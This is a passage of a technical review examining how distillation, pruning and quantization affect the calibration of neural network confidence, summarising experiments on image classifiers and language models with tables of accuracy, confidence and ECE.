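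The result reversed when Busbridge and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched the teacher's top token. By that standard, the top-token students were calibrated and the others were underconfident. Likewise, in the example above, a student that always picks the teacher's first choice agrees with the teacher 100% of the time, so a confidence of 1.0 is right and 0.6 is too low.

This is strong evidence about the effect of the training target, because the comparison changes little else. But it covers only next-token prediction by small base models. A chat model used as a teacher may already be poorly calibrated.

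Many distillation recipes fall between the two extremes because storing the full probabilities takes so much space. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, they take up roughly 129 kilobytes for every token of training text. Engineers can keep only the most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, but this inflates those probabilities. If the kept tokens have a total probability of 0.9, a top token at 0.60 becomes 0.67. Busbridge and colleagues found that keeping 128 tokens raised the student's log loss by 0.11, and that giving the true next token 30% of the weight in training brought the loss back to within 0.01 of full distillation. Training on the true tokens is also a plausible remedy for the inflated probabilities, since real text includes the rare tokens that the shortened list omits, but they did not report ECE for these results.

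### When the student knows less than the teacher

A student can be calibrated even if it is too small to copy its teacher. For example, a teacher might give answer A a probability of 0.9 on one kind of question and 0.3 on another, and be calibrated on both. If the two kinds are equally common and the student cannot tell them apart, it learns the average, 0.6, which matches how often A is right across both kinds.

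The teacher answers A on the first kind of question and B on the second, and its average confidence and accuracy are both 80%. The student answers A every time with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, so it has lost accuracy and discrimination but is still calibrated.

The students in the Apple experiment behaved similarly. The KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teachers became larger, so fidelity fell. On tokens where a student was unsure, its teacher was more confident on average, and this gap also grew with the teacher's size. Busbridge and colleagues describe the student as underestimating the teacher's confidence, but a student that is less accurate than its teacher should be less confident, and these students were well calibrated on real text.

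The averaging works only if the teacher's probabilities are right for the student's training examples. Busbridge and colleagues trained each teacher and its student on different parts of the text, so the teacher had not memorized the examples it labeled. With small image datasets, engineers usually train both networks on the same images. A large teacher may classify almost all of those images correctly and confidently, and the student then learns to be more confident than either network's accuracy on new images warrants.

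### Overconfident teachers

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled 17 image classifiers into two small networks on CIFAR-100. Teachers with lower calibration error produced more accurate students. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% of the variation in student accuracy for one network and 90% for the other, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%.

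Those correlations concern the student's accuracy, and they don't prove that calibration was the cause, because the teachers also differed in architecture and size. A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of calibration. Kim and colleagues divided a teacher's logits by 1.5 before distillation to soften its predictions. They also applied the usual distillation temperature to both models, so a student that matched its targets perfectly would have logits two-thirds the size of the teacher's original ones.

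They report the overconfident and underconfident parts of ECE separately. Subtracting the underconfident part from the overconfident part gives average confidence minus accuracy, and adding accuracy to that gives each network's average confidence. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's confidence |
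|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 to ShuffleNetV1 | 79.4 | 88.7 | 72.7 | 89.6 |
| Same pair, softened teacher | 79.4 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 81.9 |
| WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2 | 75.6 | 86.8 | 75.3 | 86.5 |
| Same pair, softened teacher | 75.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 |

In every row, the student's average confidence is within about three points of the teacher's. In the second pair, the two networks are about equally accurate, so both are overconfident by 11 points. ShuffleNetV1 has an average confidence close to its teacher's but is nearly 7 points less accurate, so it is overconfident by 17 points, compared with 9 for its teacher.

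Softening the teacher reduced the overconfident part of the student's ECE from 16.9 to 8.5 points in the first pair and from 11.1 to 2.9 in the second. Accuracy rose by at most one point, so nearly all of the improvement came from lower confidence. ShuffleNetV1 was still overconfident by 8 points, even though its softened teacher's average confidence was slightly below its accuracy. Correcting a teacher's overconfidence does not fully correct the overconfidence of a student that makes more mistakes.

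Kim and colleagues explain the effect by splitting the teacher's probabilities into a calibrated part and an overconfident part. On training images the teacher is nearly always right, so they treat the overconfident part as another copy of the true label. If it makes up a share $k$ of the teacher's output, the total weight on the label rises from $1-\lambda$ to

$$1-\lambda+\lambda k.$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, that weight rises from 0.10 to 0.55, and the student learns much less from the teacher's uncertainty.

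It is less clear whether better calibration made the students more accurate. Softening reduced ResNet32x4's ECE, but its adaptive calibration error, which covers all 100 categories, rose from 0.081 to 0.131. Kim and colleagues used the second measure for their correlations, so by their preferred standard a worse-calibrated teacher produced a better student. They suggest that a slightly underconfident teacher compensates for the complete certainty of the labels. Softer targets also carry more information about which wrong categories resemble the right one, which could raise accuracy independently of calibration.

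In *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, Yang and Song (2021) suggested that larger teachers often fail to produce better students because they are overconfident. They fitted a temperature to each ResNet teacher on CIFAR-10, which lowered its ECE from a little over 0.03 to between 0.014 and 0.021. Students of the corrected teachers were more accurate in eight of nine pairs, by at most 0.42 percentage points. However, the fitted temperature also replaced the one normally used for distillation, so the comparison changed two things. Yang and Song measured the students' accuracy but not their calibration.

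Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023), in *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, kept the teacher unchanged and added altered images to the student's training data, such as blends of two pictures or pictures with a patch pasted in from another. The teacher received only ordinary images. The student learned from the teacher on those images and from the true labels on the altered ones. On CIFAR-100, the students were better calibrated than their teachers in all six pairs. In the best case, the student's ECE was about a fifth of that of a student trained without a teacher.

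A student therefore need not inherit its teacher's miscalibration. But Mishra and colleagues also divided the distillation loss by the number of categories, which made the teacher's signal 100 times weaker on CIFAR-100. That change alone improved the student's calibration and lowered its accuracy. The students' good calibration probably comes mostly from the altered images and the weaker teacher signal.

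In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) compares a large teacher with a small student and concludes that distillation does not necessarily transfer calibration.

### When the teacher has seen the solution

A newer form of distillation uses a language model as its own teacher. The student sees only the original prompt, while the teacher is the same model with extra material in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this makes models overconfident, because the student learns the teacher's certainty without having the information it was based on. Teacher and student are the same size, so the results are evidence about the effects of distillation but not of shrinking a model.

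The method is on-policy, which means that the student writes the answers it trains on. At each token, the loss compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's:

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ is the question, $z$ is the extra material and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Each answer ends with a stated confidence between 0 and 1. The loss covers those digits as it does any other tokens, so training also moves the student's stated confidence toward the teacher's.

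Zhang and colleagues support their argument with three propositions, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a model correctly answers a certain kind of two-answer question half the time. A good hint raises its success rate to 0.9, a misleading hint lowers it to 0.1, and both hints are equally common.

The first proposition is that the student cannot reproduce the teacher's chance of success from the question alone. Without the hint, it cannot determine whether that chance is 0.9 or 0.1. The estimate that minimizes its average squared error is its own success rate of 0.5, which still leaves an error of 0.16.

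According to the second, extra information makes the teacher's output less varied on average. Either hint leaves 0.47 bits of entropy over the two answers, compared with 1 bit without a hint. Zhang and colleagues argue that a student trained to match such sharp probabilities must sharpen its own.

The third concerns how developers choose the teacher's hints. They use correct solutions or answers that have already succeeded, rather than random hints. If the teacher sees only good hints, its success rate is 0.9, and a student that adopts this rate as its confidence will be overconfident by 40 points.

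The argument depends mostly on the third proposition. The first shows that a student that averaged over all the hints would be calibrated. The second proves that the teacher's probabilities are sharp, but the step from there to a sharper student is informal and fails in the example, where the good and misleading hints favor opposite answers. A student that tried to match the teacher under both would stay at 50%. Overconfidence arises when developers select the helpful material.

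Stated confidence is especially vulnerable to this selection. A student that cannot tell different questions apart still learns some doubt about the answer, because their solutions point to different answers. But if the teacher states a confidence of 1.0 every time, averaging across questions still gives 1.0. In a tool-use prompt that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the solution given to the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The teacher may be copying that number, which would be more a fault in the prompt than a consequence of information theory.

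A teacher with the solution could in principle recognize when the student's answer is wrong and give it low confidence, because under this loss the teacher assesses the student's own answer. Its average confidence over right and wrong answers would then be close to the student's success rate.

### Did confidence rise faster than accuracy?

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tool use, where the model must choose and fill in the right software command. They compared two existing methods. SDFT shows the teacher a reference solution, and SDPO shows it one of the model's own successful answers. The table gives average stated confidence, with the overconfidence gap (confidence minus accuracy) in brackets, all in percentage points. The last two columns show the same methods with CaOPD, their proposed remedy.

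| Model and task | Original | SDFT | SDPO | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 89.7 (+58.7) | 97.2 (+48.1) | 93.5 (+12.9) | 38.2 (−11.8) | 77.0 (−3.3) |
| Qwen, tool use | 97.1 (+32.4) | 99.6 (+32.0) | 97.3 (+31.1) | 69.9 (−0.7) | 65.2 (−5.7) |
| Olmo, chemistry | 83.1 (+49.3) | 88.2 (+43.0) | 94.9 (+31.9) | 52.9 (+8.1) | 86.7 (+22.7) |
| Olmo, tool use | 91.1 (+36.7) | 98.1 (+30.5) | 98.5 (+30.5) | 89.1 (+17.0) | 78.6 (+11.0) |

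SDFT and SDPO reduced overconfidence in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons with the original model, although the paper says they systematically worsen it. Both methods raised confidence every time, but they raised accuracy by more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. On chemistry, SDFT raised Qwen's confidence from 89.7% to 97.2% and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%, which narrowed the gap from 58.7 points to 48.1. ECE also fell in all eight comparisons.

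The models were still badly overconfident after training. The evidence of harm is stronger when the test differs from the training task. After SDFT on tool use, Olmo's confidence on chemistry questions rose from 83.1% to 90.3% while its accuracy slipped from 33.8% to 32.9%, so its overconfidence grew by 8 points. In the other three cases where the test differed from the training task, overconfidence grew by only about half a point, too little to matter. The SDFT accuracies on tool use all correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 68, so that test was probably very small.

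Qwen also became more overconfident after training on chemistry and then tool use. Its tool-use accuracy was 64.7%, the same as the original model's, but its stated confidence rose from 97.1% to 99.9%. The theory predicts this rise in confidence without a gain in accuracy.

Training can also make stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. For Qwen on tool use, SDFT lowered this from 0.396 to 0.085. Unlike AUROC, this measure gives no credit for ties, so the drop mostly means that the model stated nearly the same confidence every time. But the measure improved for Qwen on chemistry and for Olmo on tool use.

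Zhang and colleagues also trained the models without a teacher, using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. GRPO left a higher ECE than SDPO in three of four cases, which casts further doubt on distillation as the main cause of the overconfidence. On these tasks, training a model for accuracy seems to leave it overconfident with or without a teacher.

### Teaching the student its own success rate

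CaOPD replaces the teacher's confidence with a measurement of how often the student succeeds. For each training question, the student writes several answers, normally eight, and a program checks them. If five are right, the measured success rate is

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{5}{8} = 0.625.$$

The program replaces the stated confidence with this number in both the student's answer and the teacher's prompt. Distillation then proceeds as before. The student still learns its reasoning from a teacher that has the solution, but it learns to state 0.625 as its confidence.

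The remedy lowered ECE in all eight comparisons with the corresponding method and changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.7 points. For Qwen on chemistry, SDPO with the remedy reached 80.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.141. RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that penalizes miscalibration directly, had a similar ECE of 0.143 but only 65.8% accuracy.

The average gap overstates how well the remedy works. For Qwen on tool use, SDFT with CaOPD had a gap of only −0.7 points but an ECE of 0.228, because overconfidence on some answers canceled underconfidence on others. Olmo remained overconfident by 22.7 points on chemistry with SDPO. One possible reason is that the success rates come from training questions, on which the model may do better than on new ones.

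The improvement also carried over unevenly to new tasks. After Qwen learned to state its measured success rate on tool use, its ECE on the chemistry test was 0.358, compared with 0.599 after plain SDFT. Training on chemistry helped little with tool use, where Qwen stated an average confidence of 95.4% and was right 64.7% of the time, almost the same as before any training.

CaOPD needs a way to check answers. Where none exists, Zhang and colleagues count how often the student's answers agree with one from the teacher, which was given the solution. For Qwen with SDFT, this worked nearly as well as checking the answers. ECE was 0.271 instead of 0.266 on chemistry and 0.240 instead of 0.228 on tool use.

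### On-policy distillation into a smaller model

On-policy distillation can also compress a model, if the teacher is larger and gets the same prompt as the student. The teacher then has no extra information in its prompt, but two features of the loss can still leave the student overconfident.

One is the order of the two models in the KL divergence. Busbridge and colleagues put the teacher first (forward KL), while on-policy methods usually put the student first (reverse KL). When a student cannot tell two kinds of question apart, forward KL teaches it the ordinary average of the teacher's probabilities. Reverse KL teaches it the geometric average, rescaled to sum to one. In the earlier example, the teacher gave answer A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The forward version leads to a confidence of 0.60, which is correct, and the reverse version leads to

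$$\frac{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.3}}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.3}+\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.7}} \approx 0.66.$$

The student is then overconfident by 6 points, although its teacher is calibrated. Busbridge and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL when distilling a 1.82-billion-parameter model into a 546-million-parameter one. The student's log loss on real text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse. Log loss depends on both calibration and accuracy, so overconfidence may account for only part of the difference.

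The other feature is that the loss barely corrects a student that is already confident. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, analyzed a common version that compares the two models only on the token the student chose. If the student gave that token a probability of $p_S$ and the teacher gave it $p_T$, the strength of the correction to its logit is

$$(1-p_S)\,\bigl|\log p_T - \log p_S\bigr|.$$

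If the student gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.60, the correction is 0.005. If the student gives it 0.50 and the teacher 0.30, the correction is 0.26, roughly 50 times as strong, even though the ratio between the probabilities is about the same. In the main experiment, which distilled a 4-billion-parameter model into one with 1.7 billion, the student gave a probability above 0.9 to about 72% of the tokens it wrote, but those tokens received only 2.4% of the total correction.

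Some of that imbalance is harmless, because teacher and student often agree on easy tokens. To test whether the confident tokens were still useful for training, Cao and colleagues trained a student on those tokens alone, and it improved substantially. They then changed the loss so that the correction is $p_S - p_T$, which raises it from 0.005 to 0.39 in the example. With the new loss, confident tokens received 46.5% of the total correction, and average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 44.4% to 51.8%. Higher accuracy doesn't prove better calibration, but the new loss lets a calibrated teacher correct an overconfident student much faster.

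Distillation can also pass on explicit judgments of reliability. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models to mark each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, using labels based on evidence from web searches. Smaller models struggled with this, so a stronger teacher corrected them token by token on their own answers. This raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on a combined measure of factual accuracy and completeness from 63.2 to 66.1. The measure applies to the final answers, which could improve even if the reliability marks became no more accurate.

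## Which form of compression harms calibration most?

No form of compression is always the worst for calibration. One direct comparison found that pruning worsened it and quantization didn't, but the pruned and quantized networks had different architectures and training. Such comparisons are rare because researchers usually test a new method against others of the same kind. The survey *Computer Vision Model Compression Techniques for Embedded Systems* (2024) reports that papers on pruning don't compare their results with distillation or any other technique.

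### Pruned and quantized image classifiers

Misra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) measured calibration in both pruned and quantized networks in *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression*. They took networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and adapted them to other datasets, including pet breeds, textures, road signs and satellite photographs.

They did this by visual prompting, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains only a border of pixels placed around every image. The method also pairs each new category with an ImageNet category and uses the ImageNet category's score as the score for the new one.

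The pruned ResNet-50s were lottery tickets, RigL networks and networks trained with AC/DC, which alternates between sparse and full training. They had a higher ECE than the unpruned network on all eight datasets, and the lottery tickets' ECE kept rising with sparsity. RigL networks were usually the worst calibrated of the three and lottery tickets the best. The tickets' ECE was around 0.10 on most datasets but passed 0.20 on pet breeds, even at the lowest sparsity.

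The quantized networks were DeiT-T and Swin-T, two small vision transformers, with weights and activations at 4, 3 or 2 bits. As precision fell from 32 bits to 2, ECE fell or stayed about the same.

The difference came from confidence. As the quantized networks lost accuracy, they also became less confident in their correct answers, and their probabilities on wrong answers became more evenly spread. In the lottery tickets, confidence in correct answers went up and down as sparsity rose, and the probabilities on wrong answers stayed about as concentrated or became more so. Misra and colleagues reason that an ideal classifier would be very uncertain whenever it is wrong, but that is a standard for discrimination rather than calibration. A calibrated model is wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence.

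The experiment can't show whether pruning or quantization was responsible, because no architecture appears in both groups. The quantized networks were also retrained by distillation, and at 4 bits they were more accurate on ImageNet than their full-precision originals. Distillation can lower confidence by itself, so the good calibration may be due more to the retraining than to quantization.

Visual prompting also limits how far the result generalizes. Pruned networks often paired new categories with unrelated ImageNet ones, and they lost accuracy on most datasets. Normal retraining, unlike visual prompting, would let the weights adapt to the new images. When Mitra and colleagues pruned classifiers and fine-tuned them on the dataset they were tested on, calibration mostly stayed the same or improved. The finding about quantization may not generalize either, since Bouguerra and colleagues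 found that quantization made many vision-language models much worse calibrated.

The results also provide little evidence about calibration when training data are scarce. Misra and colleagues tested accuracy with only a few images per category, but they measured ECE only after training on the full datasets. They explain that with so few images, compressed networks tend to memorize their training examples and become overconfident anyway.

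### A wider comparison that leaves out confidence

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven pruning, quantization and distillation methods for language models on more than 40 datasets. The table shows some of its results for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The last four columns give each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's.

| Method | Size on disk | Time to compress | Knowledge | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Safety |
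|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 15.0 GB | 41 seconds | 84 | 40 | 89 | 101 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5.4 GB | 17 minutes | 100 | 87 | 91 | 98 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 5.4 GB | 10 minutes | 100 | 81 | 93 | 84 |
| Minitron-Width, distilled | 8.5 GB | about 120 hours | 95 | 61 | 54 | 84 |

Quantization preserved the most knowledge and reasoning, but models that performed well were not always reliable. GPTQ kept 99.9% of the original model's knowledge score, but the rate of resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 87% to 37%. Across 17 combinations of model and method, retained performance correlated strongly with retained truthfulness, robustness and ethics (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90), but not significantly with safety, fairness or privacy. The jailbreak figures are uncertain because the classifier that graded the responses agreed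 with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled cases.

None of these reliability measures is confidence calibration. von Rad and colleagues used six measures from an existing benchmark called TrustLLM:

- **Truthfulness** covers factual errors, invented information and a tendency to agree with the user.
- **Safety** covers jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests and needless refusal of harmless ones.
- **Fairness** covers stereotypes, disparagement and preferences between groups.
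- **Robustness** covers noisy and unfamiliar inputs.
- **Privacy** covers careful handling of private information and leaks of it.
- **Ethics** covers moral judgments and the model's awareness of its own role and abilities.

These tests score what a model answers or does, without comparing its confidence with its accuracy. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. The large drops in accuracy after pruning are a reason to suspect overconfidence only if confidence fell less than accuracy did.

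Von Rad and colleagues use "calibration" to refer to the data used in compression. In a test with SparseGPT, they replaced the usual web text with mathematics and science problems, which raised the pruned LLaMA's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 37% to 55%. Quantized models did not clearly reason better with the new data, and one Qwen model's accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 80% to 55%.

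### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The models in the table differ in almost everything that could affect calibration, starting with memory. The pruned model takes up as much space as the original because its file stores the zeros. A more compact format could store each remaining weight in 16 bits, plus one bit per position to mark which weights remain. At 50% sparsity, that averages 9 bits per weight, about twice as many as a 4-bit model needs. If $s$ is the share of weights kept and the 4-bit model uses 4.25 bits per weight, including its scales, the two take up equal space when

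$$16s + 1 = 4.25,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.20$. Pruning would have to remove about 80% of the weights to match 4-bit quantization, and most methods lose far more accuracy at 80% sparsity than at 50%.

Two compression methods can shrink a model to the same size but change very different numbers of its decisions. When Khan and Tiwari compressed Laya to 600 mebibytes, the best rounding method changed 1.5% of its decisions, while the best choice of layers to delete changed 11.9%.

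Calibration also depends on accuracy. If a quantized model and a pruned one have the same average confidence but the pruned one is right less often, the pruned one is more overconfident, even though both methods had the same effect on average confidence. Comparing the two at equal accuracy would show whether their confidence differs for any other reason.

Models compressed to the same size by different methods usually differ in accuracy. An engineer with a fixed amount of memory should still compare models of the same size, but a researcher studying how pruning affects confidence should compare models of the same accuracy, whatever their sizes. Testing each method at several strengths would allow both comparisons.

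Retraining can change the ranking completely. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, compressed BERT, an early language model, for a task in which it decides whether one sentence follows from another. They scored how closely each compressed model's probabilities matched the original's, using

$$100\,\Bigl(1-\sqrt{\tfrac12\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)}\Bigr), \qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

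where $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' probabilities. A perfect match scores 100. The table gives this score, with accuracy in brackets.

| Retraining after compression | 45% of attention heads pruned | Quantized to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 (80.9%) | 80.8 (80.7%) |
| On the true labels | 85.5 (83.2%) | 84.8 (82.9%) |
| By distillation from the original | 93.0 (84.2%) | 93.9 (84.1%) |

Without retraining, the pruned model was clearly more faithful to the original than the quantized one, at almost the same accuracy. After distillation, the quantized model was slightly ahead. The choice of retraining changed the scores by up to 13 points, and the choice between pruning and quantization by at most 5. These scores measure fidelity, not calibration, and Xu and colleagues note that the scores favor distillation, which trains a model to match the original's probabilities. The comparison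 is also uneven because pruning made the model 1.2 times as fast, while quantization made it 1.8 times as fast.

Retraining can have a large effect even without a teacher. Deleting 12 of Laya's 28 layers changed 44.0% of its decisions on familiar kinds of question. Khan and Tiwari reduced this to 8.6% by distillation and to 9.7% by training on labels alone. Comparing a distilled model with a pruned model that hasn't been retrained would therefore mostly measure the benefit of retraining. On unfamiliar questions, distillation helped much less, reducing changed decisions from 62% to 45%.

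A fair test should also use the same compression data for every method and repeat the experiment with several samples. Williams and Aletras found that the choice of examples affected results more for pruned models than for quantized ones, and that SparseGPT varied most. A single unlucky sample could make pruning look worse than it usually is.

### Why the name of a method isn't enough

Methods with the same name can differ greatly in how much damage they do. When Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya's weights to 4 bits with one scale for each whole weight matrix, 76% of its decisions changed, compared with 5.5% when they used a separate scale for every 32 weights. An 8-bit conversion with standard software changed 30%, far more than the second 4-bit method. Nearly all of the 8-bit damage came from one kind of layer, and leaving that layer at full precision reduced the figure to 2.9%.

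The differences are just as large for calibration. *XMerge* (2026) compares six ways of removing or merging layers in Llama-3-8B, with the same reduction in depth and no retraining. On about 14,000 exam questions, ECE rose by 0.010 with the best method and by 0.110 with one of the others, an elevenfold difference within a single form of compression. The best method was the paper's own, so an independent test would be useful.

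The ranking of compression methods can also reverse from one model to another. Deleting six layers changed 3.7% of Laya's decisions across all the tests, while 4-bit rounding changed 11.0%. In a model built on mmBERT, a different base, deleting six layers changed 21.4% and rounding changed 13.2%. This may be partly because mmBERT has only 22 layers, so six is a larger share.

Deleting six layers from Laya changed few of its answers but greatly raised its ECE. Even a correct ranking of compression methods by how many answers they change could therefore be a poor guide to calibration.

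Small differences between similar methods may be due to chance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared GPTQ with AWQ at 4 bits on eight combinations of model and benchmark, giving both methods identical compression data. Drawing a different sample of that data reversed which method was more accurate in five of the eight. In one case the two were 0.58 points apart on 1,000 questions, but they disagreed about 17.7% of the questions, with one right and the other wrong. Showing that the two methods are within 2 points of each other would take about

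$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{0.177}}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}730$$

questions, where the first two numbers set the test's error rates. Singh tested accuracy only. The same caution applies to ECE, which depends on accuracy and adds noise from binning.

### A large compressed model or a small original

When computer memory is limited, people often have to choose between a large compressed model and a small uncompressed one. The large model can be much more accurate. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports that a 4-bit model with 9 billion parameters completed 80.0% of its tasks, compared with 81.3% for the uncompressed version. The 4-bit model was also more accurate, smaller and faster than an uncompressed model with 4 billion parameters.

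Calibration can lead to the opposite conclusion, as two models that Khan and colleagues tested illustrate. Qwen3-1.7B would take up about 0.9 gigabytes at 4 bits, and Qwen3-0.6B about 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits, if every weight were stored at its nominal precision. The real sizes are closer because the researchers left the larger model's token vectors at 16 bits.

| | Qwen3-1.7B at 4 bits | Qwen3-0.6B at 16 bits |
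|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.618 | 0.494 |
| Average confidence | 0.902 | 0.676 |
| ECE | 0.284 | 0.182 |
| AUROC | 0.750 | 0.687 |
| Accuracy, averaged over four answer orders | 0.667 | 0.547 |
| ECE, averaged over four answer orders | 0.086 | 0.032 |

The larger model gets 12 more questions right in every hundred, and its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. But it is overconfident by 28 points, compared with 18 for the smaller model. Averaging the probabilities over four orderings of the answer options greatly reduces the ECE of both models, but the smaller one remains better calibrated.

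Quantization caused less than half of the difference in calibration between the small model and the 4-bit larger model. At 16 bits, the larger model's ECE was already 0.240, which is 0.058 above the small model's, and rounding to 4 bits added another 0.044.

The larger model is better for answering as many questions correctly as possible and for identifying which answers most need checking. The small model is safer if other software will use the probabilities uncorrected, although both models are too overconfident for that. A fitted temperature might correct much of the larger model's overconfidence, but it couldn't make the small model more accurate.

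The larger model loses its advantage if it is compressed too much. At 3 bits, Qwen3-1.7B did little better than guessing, and the smaller uncompressed model beat it on accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

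## Which inputs lose reliable confidence first?

Compression tends to change a network's answers first on inputs where the original network was unsure. It is much less certain that compression makes confidence less reliable on unusual inputs, partly because researchers mix up four kinds of input: those the original was unsure about, those it gets wrong, those unlike most of the training data (atypical inputs), and those from outside the training distribution.

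An input can be one of these without being another. Suppose a network sorts photographs into dogs, cats and birds.

| Photograph and answer | Unsure | Wrong | Atypical | Outside the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog beside a cat, labeled "dog"; answer "dog" at 0.52 | Yes | No | No | No |
| An ordinary dog that someone mislabeled "cat"; answer "dog" at 0.98 | No | Yes | No | No |
| A penguin; answer "bird" at 0.97 | No | No | Yes | No |
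| A traffic sign; answer "bird" at 0.95 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Penguins are rare among photographs of birds, but the network may still recognize them easily. A traffic sign shown to an animal classifier is outside the training distribution and has no right answer. Any confidence is too high, so researchers check whether the network is less confident on such inputs than on familiar ones. A dog in thicker fog than any training photograph contains is also outside the training distribution, but it has a right answer, so researchers can measure calibration on images like it.

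### Images whose answers change

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for the images that compression affects most. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for each compression setting and picked out the test images where the compressed networks' most common answer differed from that of the uncompressed networks. This method detects changed answers and doesn't measure calibration. They avoided using confidence because neural networks' probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

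At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.6%, and the answer changed on 5,136 of the 50,000 images. Many of those changes were probably chance differences between separately trained networks. Rounding weights to 16 bits left accuracy almost the same but still changed 2,019 answers. Two 8-bit methods changed only slightly more, 2,093 and 2,193. By this measure, heavy pruning had a clear effect and 8-bit quantization had almost none.

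Hooker and colleagues also found that pruning affected some categories much more than others. At 90% sparsity, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average in 637 of 1,000 categories. With 16-bit rounding, the number was 58, but their test would flag about 50 by chance.

To learn what the changed images had in common, they asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images, half of which had changed answers.

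| What people saw | Changed images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| A fine distinction between similar categories | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| A wrong or inadequate label | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| A drawing, sculpture or other abstract version | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Blur, added text or other corruption | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Most of the difference comes from ambiguity and bad labels, not rarity. A photograph of a canoe and its paddle may be typical of both categories, but ImageNet accepts only one label. Abstract pictures are the clearest examples of atypical images in the table, and their difference is about 14 images.

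The original network was also often wrong on the images whose predictions changed after pruning. It correctly classified 39.8% of those that changed at 90% sparsity, compared with 81.2% of the rest. For those that changed at 30% sparsity, its accuracy was 26.2%, so heavier pruning affected images that the original classified more accurately.

The evidence on rarity is stronger in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where people with uncommon attributes made up a disproportionate share of the images whose predictions changed. Hooker and colleagues suggest that a large network uses much of its extra capacity to learn rare examples.

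### Calibration on atypical inputs

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, measured calibration on atypical inputs, but only in uncompressed models. They define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y),$$

where $P(x \mid y)$ is how likely category $y$ is to produce that input. An input is atypical if no category is likely to produce it. They estimated these probabilities by fitting a normal distribution to each category's training examples, using the vectors from the network's next-to-last layer. For a language model, they used the probability that the model gives to the prompt.

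For image classifiers, a text classifier and the language model Alpaca 7B, accuracy fell and ECE rose as inputs became more atypical. Even among image predictions with similar confidence, those on atypical inputs were right less often.

They also proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple two-answer classifier, with normally distributed inputs. Overconfidence grows with an input's distance from the center of the data, and the effect is larger with fewer training examples. Limited data leaves errors in the fitted weights, which shift the score more for inputs far from the center. The proof assumes that most true probabilities are close to one half, where random error raises confidence without raising accuracy. Rounding also adds errors to weights, so it might have a similar effect, but the theorem does not cover it.

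A single temperature cannot correct typical and atypical inputs equally well. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each group, the more atypical groups needed higher ones. They therefore proposed a correction that depends on atypicality:

$$\log \hat{q}_k = \phi(a)\log p_k + S_k + \text{constant}, \qquad \phi(a) = c_0 + c_1a + c_2a^2.$$

Multiplying by $\phi$ has the same effect as a temperature of $1/\phi$. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, and ignoring $S_k$, a typical image with $\phi = 1$ keeps its confidence of 0.84, while an atypical one with $\phi = 0.5$ drops to 0.63. $S_k$ raises or lowers the score of a whole category and can change the answer. Minimizing log loss on held-out examples gives all these numbers.

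The method improved calibration across the atypicality groups. On photographs of skin conditions, its accuracy was at least 0.69 for every skin-tone group. No group exceeded 0.63 with ordinary temperature scaling or with a separate temperature for each skin tone. Changing the temperature cannot change a model's answers, so the gain in accuracy must come from the category corrections.

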